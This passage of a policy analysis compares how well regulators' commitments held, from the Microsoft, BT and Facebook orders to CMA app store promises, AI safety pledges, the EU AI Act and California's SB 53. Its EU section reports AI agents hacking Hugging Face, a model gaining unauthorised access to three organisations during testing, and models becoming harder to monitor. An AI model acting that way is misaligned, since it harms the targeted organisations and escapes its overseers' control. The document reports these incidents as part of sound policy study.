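| Facebook, 2012 | FTC order, backed by penalties | Outside assessor every two years | Alleged deception from 2012; $5 billion penalty | Press reports | Stricter order in 2020, now in dispute |

The US Microsoft judgment and the BT undertakings held better than the other two arrangements, though neither fully succeeded. Microsoft took years to produce adequate documentation, and BT could keep its promises without giving Openreach real independence. All four arrangements were legally binding, so legal force does not explain the difference. The size of the possible penalty does not explain it either, because the two companies that paid enormous fines were the ones whose promises failed most clearly.

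Differences in monitoring better explain which undertakings held. Microsoft's technical committee examined the documentation directly and had the time and skill to find mistakes. It is an obvious precedent for putting outside experts inside an AI developer. In Europe, the Commission relied on Microsoft's assurance that the choice screen was working. Facebook had an independent assessor, but the 2012 order required a certificate about its privacy programme, and a company can have a well-documented programme while misleading people about a particular setting.

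Facebook's two orders also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Under the first, the assessor certified the company's controls during the alleged violations. Under the second, which required independent testing, the assessor reported deficiencies within about three years. The stricter rules probably contributed to this change. But Facebook was also under far more scrutiny after 2018, and its programme had become larger and more complicated, so the assessor might have found more problems even under the old rules.

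Undertakings also held better when someone outside the company had a reason to complain and could see what was wrong. A broadband provider knows when its customers wait too long for a new line, and a software company can tell when its product does not work with Windows. Browser makers could see that the choice screen was missing, although apparently nobody got the Commission to act for over a year. Facebook's users, by contrast, had little chance of finding out which apps had taken their data from their friends' accounts.

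Finding a problem is only useful if the regulator can act on it. Ofcom told BT what it would have to accept, and BT gave in within months because the alternative was an imposed separation. Microsoft agreed to extend its US terms while the documentation was unfinished. The FTC has a critical report on Facebook from its assessor but has spent more than three years arguing over whether it may act on the findings. A clause in the 2019 settlement stating who could tighten the terms, and when, might have avoided most of that dispute.

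Whether a promise holds probably also depends on what kind of promise it is. Microsoft could break its promise by forgetting a choice screen in one software release, and Facebook could quickly change a settings page. Once BT had turned Openreach into a company, compliance depended less on thousands of people making the right decision every day. Few AI safety promises could be built into a company's structure in this way, since most concern how a developer will train, test and guard its models.

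We cannot tell from four cases how much each of these factors contributed, especially as several occurred together. For example, the US Microsoft judgment had the strongest monitor, but it also followed a court defeat and had a judge supervising it. The cases may also make binding commitments look less reliable than they are, because all four are famous and companies rarely become famous for keeping their promises.

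Poor monitoring can make a company's compliance look better than it is. If PwC's reviews had been the only evidence, Facebook's first order would have looked like a success until 2018, and Amazon's and Meta's UK commitments could look successful now for the same reason. A strict monitor finds more faults, which makes a company's record look worse.

A better test would take every binding commitment that a regulator accepted over some period and check equally carefully whether each company complied. Counting fines would not show how often companies complied. The European Commission gained the power to accept binding commitments in May 2004 and first fined a company for breaking one in March 2013. Nearly every company may have complied before then, or the Commission may have missed other breaches, as it missed the absence of Microsoft's browser choice screen from millions of computers.

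## Whether promises without legal force hold: app stores and AI pledges

Microsoft, BT and Facebook all made promises that a court or regulator could enforce. Since April 2026, Apple and Google have run their UK app stores under promises that the CMA supervises but cannot enforce. AI developers have been making pledges to governments since 2023, mostly without a regulator supervising them.

### Why the CMA took promises it could not enforce

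To give a company strategic market status, the CMA must find that its power over some digital activity is both large and entrenched, and that its position there is strategically important. The CMA (2025) designated Apple and Google on 22 October 2025, after nine months of investigation. The designations last five years and cover the companies' mobile operating systems, app stores and browsers. According to the CMA, between 90% and 100% of UK mobile devices run on one of the two platforms.

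Designation does not mean that a company has done anything wrong, and it changes little by itself. Each conduct requirement needs its own legal process and public consultation.

App developers had complained for years about how Apple and Google ran their app stores. Developers need Apple's approval to reach iPhone users and rely largely on Google's to reach Android users, yet both companies also make their own apps. In *Views sought*, the CMA's call for evidence, one developer describes designing entire workflows around Apple's inconsistent app reviews. Others feared that Apple and Google would rank their own apps higher or copy ideas from the apps they reviewed.

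In 2024 the CMA rejected Google's offer of legally binding commitments about payments in its Play Store, sixteen months after first consulting on them, because they did not go far enough. It also closed the case, along with a parallel one about Apple. Linklaters' *Let's just wait and DMCC* explains that the CMA was counting on its forthcoming powers over digital companies. When the CMA obtained those powers, its first step on mobile platforms was to accept non-binding promises, although these dealt with different complaints.

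The 2024 Act allows binding commitments, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. But a company can give them only to settle certain formal investigations, and none was open here. The CMA instead decided not to prioritize conduct requirements on these subjects for now, and the Act requires it to keep that decision under review.

### What Apple and Google promised

Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) and a parallel document from Google (2026) set out the final terms, which took effect on 1 April 2026.

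| Subject | Apple | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of app review | Aims to decide on 90% of submissions within 24 hours | Sets no target, but reports a recent average of under a day |
| Rejected apps | Explains the reason and allows an appeal to its App Review Board | Explains the reason, and a different reviewer hears the appeal |
| Ranking in search results | Does not favour its own apps, and gives about a week's notice of major changes | Ranks its own and others' apps in the same way, and gives "reasonable notice" of changes |
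| Developers' data | Requires a legal review before staff can see it, and logs who does | Does not use non-public Play Store data to develop its own apps |
| Access to phone features | Considers requests against published criteria | Not covered |

The last row concerns interoperability, which here means letting other companies' products use the same phone features as Apple's own. Suppose a British company makes a smartwatch and wants it to connect to an iPhone as smoothly as an Apple Watch does. The company can fill in a form, and Apple will try to tell it within four weeks whether the request is eligible. Apple then weighs how many people and developers would use the feature, whether it fits Apple's priorities for the year, what it would cost to build, its effect on matters such as security and battery life, and Apple's intellectual property. If Apple says no, it has to explain how it applied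 these criteria.

Apple does not promise to approve any request or to decide by a particular date, and it may charge for a feature if it builds it. Open Web Advocacy's *Our submission to the CMA on Apple’s iOS interoperability commitments* objects that Apple could keep rejecting requests while complying in full. In that case, the smartwatch company would have received the fair hearing that the terms require but would still have no access.

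A legal right to interoperability does not guarantee quick results either. FSFE (2026), a European free-software campaign group, reports that Apple received 56 requests under the EU's Digital Markets Act between May 2025 and 22 March 2026. After accepting a request, Apple can take up to 24 months to carry it out. But a developer in the EU can at least argue that the law entitles it to access.

#### The figures and the dates

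The CMA relies for its information on complaints from developers, figures the companies publish, further figures they give it in confidence, and its legal power to demand more.

Apple has to publish yearly UK figures on submissions, rejections, removals and appeals. It also has to publish the share of reviews it completed within 24 hours and within four days, and the share of appeals it completed within 60 days. Google publishes UK figures on submissions and rejections twice a year. Once a year it publishes its average and median review times worldwide, and the time within which it completes 99% of reviews.

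For a worried developer, the 99th percentile is the most useful of Google's figures. Suppose 98 of every 100 reviews take 12 hours and the other two take 20 days. The average is about 21 hours, so Google could truthfully say it reviews apps in under a day on average, but the 99th percentile is 20 days.

The confidential reports cover more sensitive matters, including the data used by the ranking systems and the results of Apple's internal checks on who has used developers' data. Both companies had to send their first half-yearly reports to the CMA by 30 September 2026. Google also had to publish its first UK figures, for April to June, by that date, and Apple had to publish its first report on interoperability requests, for January to June. The first full annual reports on app review are due by 31 March 2027.

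The CMA promised to publish its own assessments, the first before the end of 2026, the second in the second quarter of 2027 and the third later that year. On 5 December 2026, its case page for Apple, *Apple’s mobile platform*, did not yet list any. The CMA has therefore not yet said publicly whether the promises have been kept.

### The case against, and the CMA's reply

The CMA received 53 responses to its proposal: 34 from individuals and small developers, 15 from trade bodies and four from large developers. Most opposed the commitments and wanted conduct requirements straight away.

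The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents more than 80 companies, made the most detailed case against Apple's and Google's commitments. It argued that a breach would leave the CMA back at "square one". The CMA would need about two months to draft a requirement, at least one to consult on it and two more to revise it, and the company would then have perhaps six months to implement it. Only then, after about eleven months, could the CMA investigate a breach of the requirement. The coalition called this a "regulatory holiday" in which Apple and Google could ignore their promises without consequence.

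The CMA admitted that the "lack of direct enforcement" was the main drawback of the commitments, but expected that it could impose a requirement faster than if it started from nothing. It would base the requirement on the commitments, which would reduce the design work, and the companies' own reports would supply much of the evidence.

The CMA's work on steering, which means letting app developers direct customers to payment options outside the app, gives some idea of how long a binding requirement on app review would take. The CMA proposed binding rules on steering on 30 June 2026 and published the responses in August, but by early December, more than five months after the proposal, it had announced no final rules. The coalition had allowed a minimum of three months for the same steps. A requirement on app review might well go through faster, because steering involves a great deal of money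 and is harder to settle than the wording of promises Apple and Google have already accepted. Still, developers would probably wait most of a year to see any effect.

Developers have also lost the chance to sue. Anyone harmed when a company breaks a conduct requirement can claim damages, but they can't if it breaks a non-statutory commitment. The coalition pointed out that lawsuits would have given the companies another reason to comply, even if the CMA was busy with other things.

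The coalition also argued that the two companies failed the CMA's own tests for accepting commitments, including those on past conduct and observable compliance. It pointed out that a US court had held Apple in contempt over its payment rules, that the Dutch competition authority had to fine Apple repeatedly to make it comply with a decision about dating apps, and that only Apple and Google could see how their ranking systems worked. The CMA answered that the likelihood of detection and the threat of a conduct requirement gave both companies strong reasons to comply. It has the same powers to investigate as it would under a binding rule, so it could, for example, demand a demonstration of a ranking algorithm, or appoint an outside expert if it suspected a breach.

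That answer is reasonable on monitoring, because the CMA does not depend on the companies' goodwill for information, but it is less convincing on past conduct. If Apple defied a court order in the United States, a promise that carries no penalty needs stronger backing than the prospect of a rule next year.

The consumer organisation Which? (2026) was more sympathetic. It agreed that commitments were the quickest route and that formal requirements would take staff away from other work. But it noticed that the CMA had been inconsistent. In a separate case about Google's search engine, the CMA had justified a binding rule on moving personal data by arguing that people could not trust Google's existing practice enough without legal backing. People also lacked trust in existing practice in the app stores, but there the CMA had accepted only promises. The CMA's reply defends commitments mainly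 on speed and does not address this comparison.

Which? also feared that other designated companies would now offer weak promises first and use them to delay stronger rules. The CMA can guard against this to some extent by refusing such promises.

#### What the objections changed

The consultation did improve the terms. The consumer group Which? had asked why Google could not publish its average and median review times, and Google agreed to do so. Apple's data safeguards had covered only material that developers submit for review, and Apple extended them to everything it holds through running the App Store. Both companies agreed to tell the CMA more promptly if they found that someone had looked at a developer's data for competitive purposes.

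Other changes were smaller than they look. Apple confirmed that "of course" it would not retaliate against developers who complain, but kept the right to respond to a developer that "has not acted in good faith". Google will not rank an app higher "solely" because the app is likely to earn Google more money, so revenue could still be one of several reasons.

Existing law seems to protect developers better than Apple's promise on changes to its review guidelines does. Apple undertakes to announce a material change on the day it takes effect, but the coalition pointed out that existing UK regulations require at least 15 days' notice of changes to a platform's terms. Apple added a footnote saying that it was "cognisant" of those regulations. The CMA was content that developers would get time to adapt after an announcement.

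### Where the CMA chose binding rules instead

The CMA has not relied on promises alone. Its proposed steering rules would cap Apple's and Google's fees on purchases made outside an app at less than their current commissions (Stanciuc, *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments*, 2026). Apple called the proposal "highly intrusive" and said it amounted to price regulation (iClarified, *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation*, 2026).

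On 20 October 2026 the CMA also proposed a binding rule on the iPhone's contactless chip. Apple would have to let other companies use the chip on fair terms, so they could offer rivals to Apple Pay and Apple Wallet. The CMA expects to turn next to browsers and connected devices such as watches and headphones.

Steering and contactless access both threaten income that Apple wants to keep, while the app store promises cost far less. The CMA described those promises as partly "codifying" what the companies already did, and Google said in *An update on the CMA's assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) that its practices were already fair, objective and transparent. A company might keep promises this cheap even if the threat behind them is weak. If the first reports show good compliance, that will be good news for app developers, but it won't tell us much about whether a company would keep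 an expensive promise on the same terms.

### The 2023 White House pledges

AI companies' pledges have a longer record. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included having people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

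Nobody had set up a way to check what the companies did next. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper for a 2025 academic conference on AI and ethics. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, giving 480 answers each. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

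A company scored a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked. For example, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, it had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company might have kept a promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

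The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%).

| Group | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Ten non-members | 41% |

The Frontier Model Forum is the leading developers' industry association for safety. Its members may score higher because it helps them comply, but they also have the most safety staff and the most practice at publishing reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose business already fitted the commitments.

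The best-kept commitment was on labelling and tracing AI-generated images and sound, with an average score of 92%. This average is inflated because companies with no models that generate images or sound got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper gives 23% in one place, but its individual company scores average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some had good reasons to keep quiet about security, and some hardly developed models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria through public documents, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the others. The next-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies have little reason to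 hide these rewards, since outsiders must know about them to claim them.

Scores varied widely between individual questions. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their safety teams, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

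We cannot tell from the study how much the pledges achieved, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that did not sign. OpenAI, for example, would presumably have tested its models for dangerous behaviour without a pledge. The pledges' wording also made scoring harder. Companies agreed "generally" to advance privacy and protect children, and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse.

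The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the companies' commitments. By 2026 the commitments were mostly of historical interest, and the White House had a new voluntary accord with six companies.

### The Seoul commitments and the power to rewrite them

The next large set of pledges was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level.

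It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Several leading developers had written theirs before the Seoul summit. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August 2025. xAI received some criticism for the delay but no penalty.

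The promise not to build or release a dangerous model is much harder to test, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and can change that decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example. The first version, from September 2023, set safety levels that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and it committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third level, the company narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with standing access to the systems that process model weights.

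A bigger change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the general promise to pause on its own. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful developers carried on. In place of the old promise, it offered a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

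Anthropic may have been right on both occasions. The insider threat might have been impossible to eliminate in 2025, and the new risk reports give outsiders information that the old policy did not. The company also published the changes, which is how critics knew about them. But it needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. By contrast, Google could not have changed its Privacy Sandbox commitments without the CMA's agreement and, for significant changes, a public consultation.

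OpenAI wrote this kind of flexibility into its framework in advance, stating in April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Including such a clause may be more honest than quietly dropping a pledge later, but it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

In 2024 and 2025, a company that missed the Seoul deadline or weakened its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Laws in California and the EU have since made some such promises enforceable.

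### How much difference the reserve power makes

The most important difference between the two groups is what can happen after a company breaks a promise. The CMA already has the legal power to turn a failed commitment by Apple or Google into a binding rule. Neither the White House nor the Seoul hosts had a comparable power when the AI companies signed in 2023 and 2024. They would have needed new legislation, which a company deciding whether to spend money on a pledge could reasonably have thought unlikely.

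This does not prove that the reserve power produces compliance. There are no published results for the app stores, and the two sets of promises differ in other ways. The app store terms contain dates and percentages, and the CMA can demand evidence from the companies. The White House pledges were vague and did not require the companies to prove anything. More precise wording and compulsory reports might have raised the AI companies' scores even without the threat of a rule.

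The AI companies best kept the promises that suited their business. Similarly, the app store promises largely describe what Apple and Google say they were already doing. When Anthropic's promise to pause became too expensive, no regulator could hold the company to it or negotiate a replacement. The CMA could do both if Apple tried to drop one of its promises, although Apple might gain most of a year before a binding rule took effect.

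Apple's interoperability promise may be the first real test. Suppose its reports show that it turned down nearly every request because the features did not fit its priorities. Apple could correctly say that it had followed the procedure. The CMA has said it would consider specific requirements if Apple routinely refused requests without good reason, so it would have to decide whether Apple's priorities were a good reason.

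## Which laws give a regulator leverage over AI developers

The reserve powers behind Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments and the app store promises come from competition law, which gives a regulator very little leverage over the safety of an AI model.

### What competition law can reach

To act, a competition regulator must show that a company has a great deal of market power and that some harm follows from it. Suppose a developer with a tenth of the market launches a model that can help people design a dangerous virus. The developer is not dominant, so the ban on abusing a dominant position does not apply. Even if it were dominant, the CMA would have to show that the launch weakened competition or exploited customers, and most of the people a virus would harm are neither rivals nor customers of the developer.

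Competition law is more useful against AI companies that mistreat their rivals. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut competing AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. In October 2025 the UK's CMA gave Google strategic market status in search. The designation covers the AI-written answers above Google's search results but not, for now, the Gemini assistant.

Microsoft may be the next company to receive strategic market status. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft that status in business software, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. When the CMA announced the case in spring 2026, it counted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as part of that software. A designation could therefore lead to rules on whether rival assistants work properly with Word and Excel, but it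 would not let the CMA test whether the models behind Copilot could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

In theory the CMA could go easier on Microsoft over bundling in return for better safety testing, but a court could overturn that decision if it found that the CMA had used its power for a purpose Parliament did not intend.

### A commitments power written for AI

The EU's AI Act contains the closest equivalent to the procedure the CMA used with Google. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause serious harm across the EU. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

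The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands changes to a model. If the developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*, paragraph 3).

This is much like section 31A of the UK Competition Act, except that the developer does not need to have market power. A company of any size could give the Commission binding commitments, but only if its models pose systemic risk.

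Article 93(3) is one sentence long and leaves out most of what made the CMA's procedure work. The Commission does not have to consult anyone before accepting an offer. The Act also has no rules on how long commitments last, who monitors them, or how the two sides can change or end them. In the Privacy Sandbox case, Google added a monitoring trustee only after the first public consultation. The Commission could consult outsiders and insist on a trustee, but it could also agree the commitments privately with the developer.

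### From a question to a recall

The Commission's powers run roughly from mild to severe, though it doesn't have to use them in this order.

1. **Information request.** The AI Office asks for documents or answers. It can fine a developer that does not comply, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
2. **Evaluation.** The Commission tests the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code, the model weights and the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers are doing.
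3. **Structured dialogue.** The two sides discuss possible changes. Each invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, so a developer gains little by dragging out the talks.
4. **Binding commitments.** The Commission accepts the developer's offer under Article 93(3).
5. **Requested measures.** The Commission asks the developer to comply with particular duties or, after an evaluation has raised serious concern, to reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
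6. **Fine.** The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, sets out the details of access and timing. It also allows urgent interim measures. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A developer might well challenge this in court, because Article 93 itself refers only to requesting restrictions.

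The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, €4 billion of it from the EU, could be fined up to €600 million. It would lose €2 billion in revenue if the Commission kept its main model off the EU market for a year and that model brought in half its EU revenue.

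The power to restrict a model is therefore the larger threat, if developers believe the Commission would use it. They may doubt that the Commission would deny European businesses a tool their American competitors could still buy.

#### If a developer breaks a binding commitment

The Act is less clear about broken commitments than the UK law has been since 2025. The Commission can fine a developer that infringes the Act, mishandles an information request, ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access to a model. Breaking a commitment is not expressly listed. The Commission could argue that a developer that breaks one has infringed the Act or ignored a requested measure, but no court has had to decide.

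The procedural rules let the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a developer breaches its binding commitments. If that turns out to be the only sanction, the Commission will be in roughly the same position as the CMA was with Google in 2022, unable to fine a company directly for the breach.

Commitments also affect fines for other infringements. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission, when it sets a fine, to take into account any commitments the developer made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The Act does not specify how much weight they carry, but a developer that made serious commitments and kept them can presumably expect a lower fine, which gives it a reason to offer them early.

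### How the code of practice fits in

Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how a developer can meet them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the main promises on safety:

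- The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, with a margin for error.
- It goes ahead with development or launch only if it judges the risks acceptable.
- It sends the AI Office a report on each model before launch.
- It reports serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.
- It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of later changes, within five working days of confirming them.

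Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

Under the code, as under the Seoul commitments, each developer decides which risks are acceptable and can revise its framework later. But the code is backed by the Act's legal duties. If a signatory ignores its own framework, the Commission can treat that as evidence that the company has failed to reduce risks as the law requires, whereas the governments at Seoul could only have complained.

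### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents AI developers in their dealings with the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's approach had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

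Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after launch. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some advanced developers received no formal request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

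The next requests concerned actual incidents. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

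In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. By 6 December it had announced no binding commitments from any developer under Article 93(3). The power had existed for four months, so this is not a sign of failure, but nobody yet knows how the Commission would negotiate or what it would accept.

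#### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and a separate exemption covers pre-market research and testing. Lawyers told reporters in October that these provisions put both incidents outside the Act.

The exclusion for unlaunched models would not help the company if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that an agent attacking real organisations was operating in those conditions, even though nobody planned it. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

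If the lawyers are right, the Commission's strongest powers apply mainly once a model is on the market, so a developer would have little legal reason to offer commitments about how it contains its models before launch. This matters because the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

#### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims.

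The European Commission's AI Office has limited capacity to supervise negotiated agreements. Shortly before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A panel of 60 outside experts also advises the office and held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Forty people might be able to supervise one or two agreements closely, but they would struggle to do so for every leading developer while also running investigations.

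### What Britain lacks

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said Parliament's early factory laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state appointed inspectors, at first just four for thousands of mills. The comparison suits the EU better than Britain, because the EU has a law but perhaps too few inspectors. Britain has no such law for the more than a hundred technical experts at its AI Security Institute to enforce.

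The institute still depends on developers' cooperation. To bargain with developers, a regulator would need several of the powers that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found missing, such as a right of access to models and authority to halt a launch. Without these, Britain's main leverage when it makes a request is that Parliament might legislate later. Narayan promised that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but did not announce a general AI bill.

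#### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government has sought narrower powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services such as energy. On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent similar ones, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

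Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. Smith thinks the government could use it to inspect AI companies, test their systems, order them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the law could also cover its developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. Smith opposes giving ministers so much discretion with so little debate, and expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause.

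Both descriptions can be right, because a clause can give ministers wide powers and leave them to settle the details later. The government plans to consult the industry and make secondary legislation, and until then the clause will not require developers to do anything. The clause's connection to essential services also limits its use. A regulator could probably use it to ask whether a model might attack the electricity grid, but it would be an odd basis for questions about biological weapons.

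*Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed a stronger power while the bill was in the Commons. The Labour MP wanted ministers to be able to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, during an emergency. In November Britain still lacked such a power.

### Promises to American states

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but state officials have obtained some enforceable promises from AI developers.

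#### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity's assets have to serve its stated purpose. OpenAI's is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. When the company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional business, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Either could have sued to stop the change.

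Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring in October 2025, after more than a year of talks. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards or halt a model's launch, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
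- The committee's chair does not sit on the commercial company's board but can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI gives Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

These are supervised commitments, though they aren't called that, and they deal with safety directly, which the CMA's commitments could not. But the states did not set a standard for judging whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's directors decide when to stop a launch, and an attorney general could object only if the directors seemed to be neglecting the mission.

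The states' leverage was also greatest before they agreed. A court would be much more reluctant to undo the restructuring now that investors have bought shares relying on it. No attorney general could use the same leverage over Anthropic, Google or Meta, because none of them began as a charity.

#### California's SB 53

California has a more general law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

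SB 53 turns what used to be a pledge into a legal duty, although the state does not negotiate or approve the terms. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wanted a regulator to send weak rules back to the company. Under SB 53, a developer can write a weak framework, or weaken a strong one as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, but it could not have ignored the promise while keeping it on its website.

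An early dispute showed that whether a developer has complied with its own framework can depend on the wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. If a regulator had been required to approve the framework, it could have removed the ambiguity beforehand.

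SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the AI Act may not. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from this use. They also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have qualified on that ground.

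Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold and trivial for OpenAI or Google. If a developer would lose $50 million by delaying a launch to follow its framework, the fine alone would not persuade it to wait. Bad publicity or its own employees might, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

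### Two AI companies bound under other laws

Data protection and consumer law have already produced binding promises from AI companies, on narrower subjects.

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order against X, which had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Within days X undertook to stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it agreed to make this permanent, and the court case ended.

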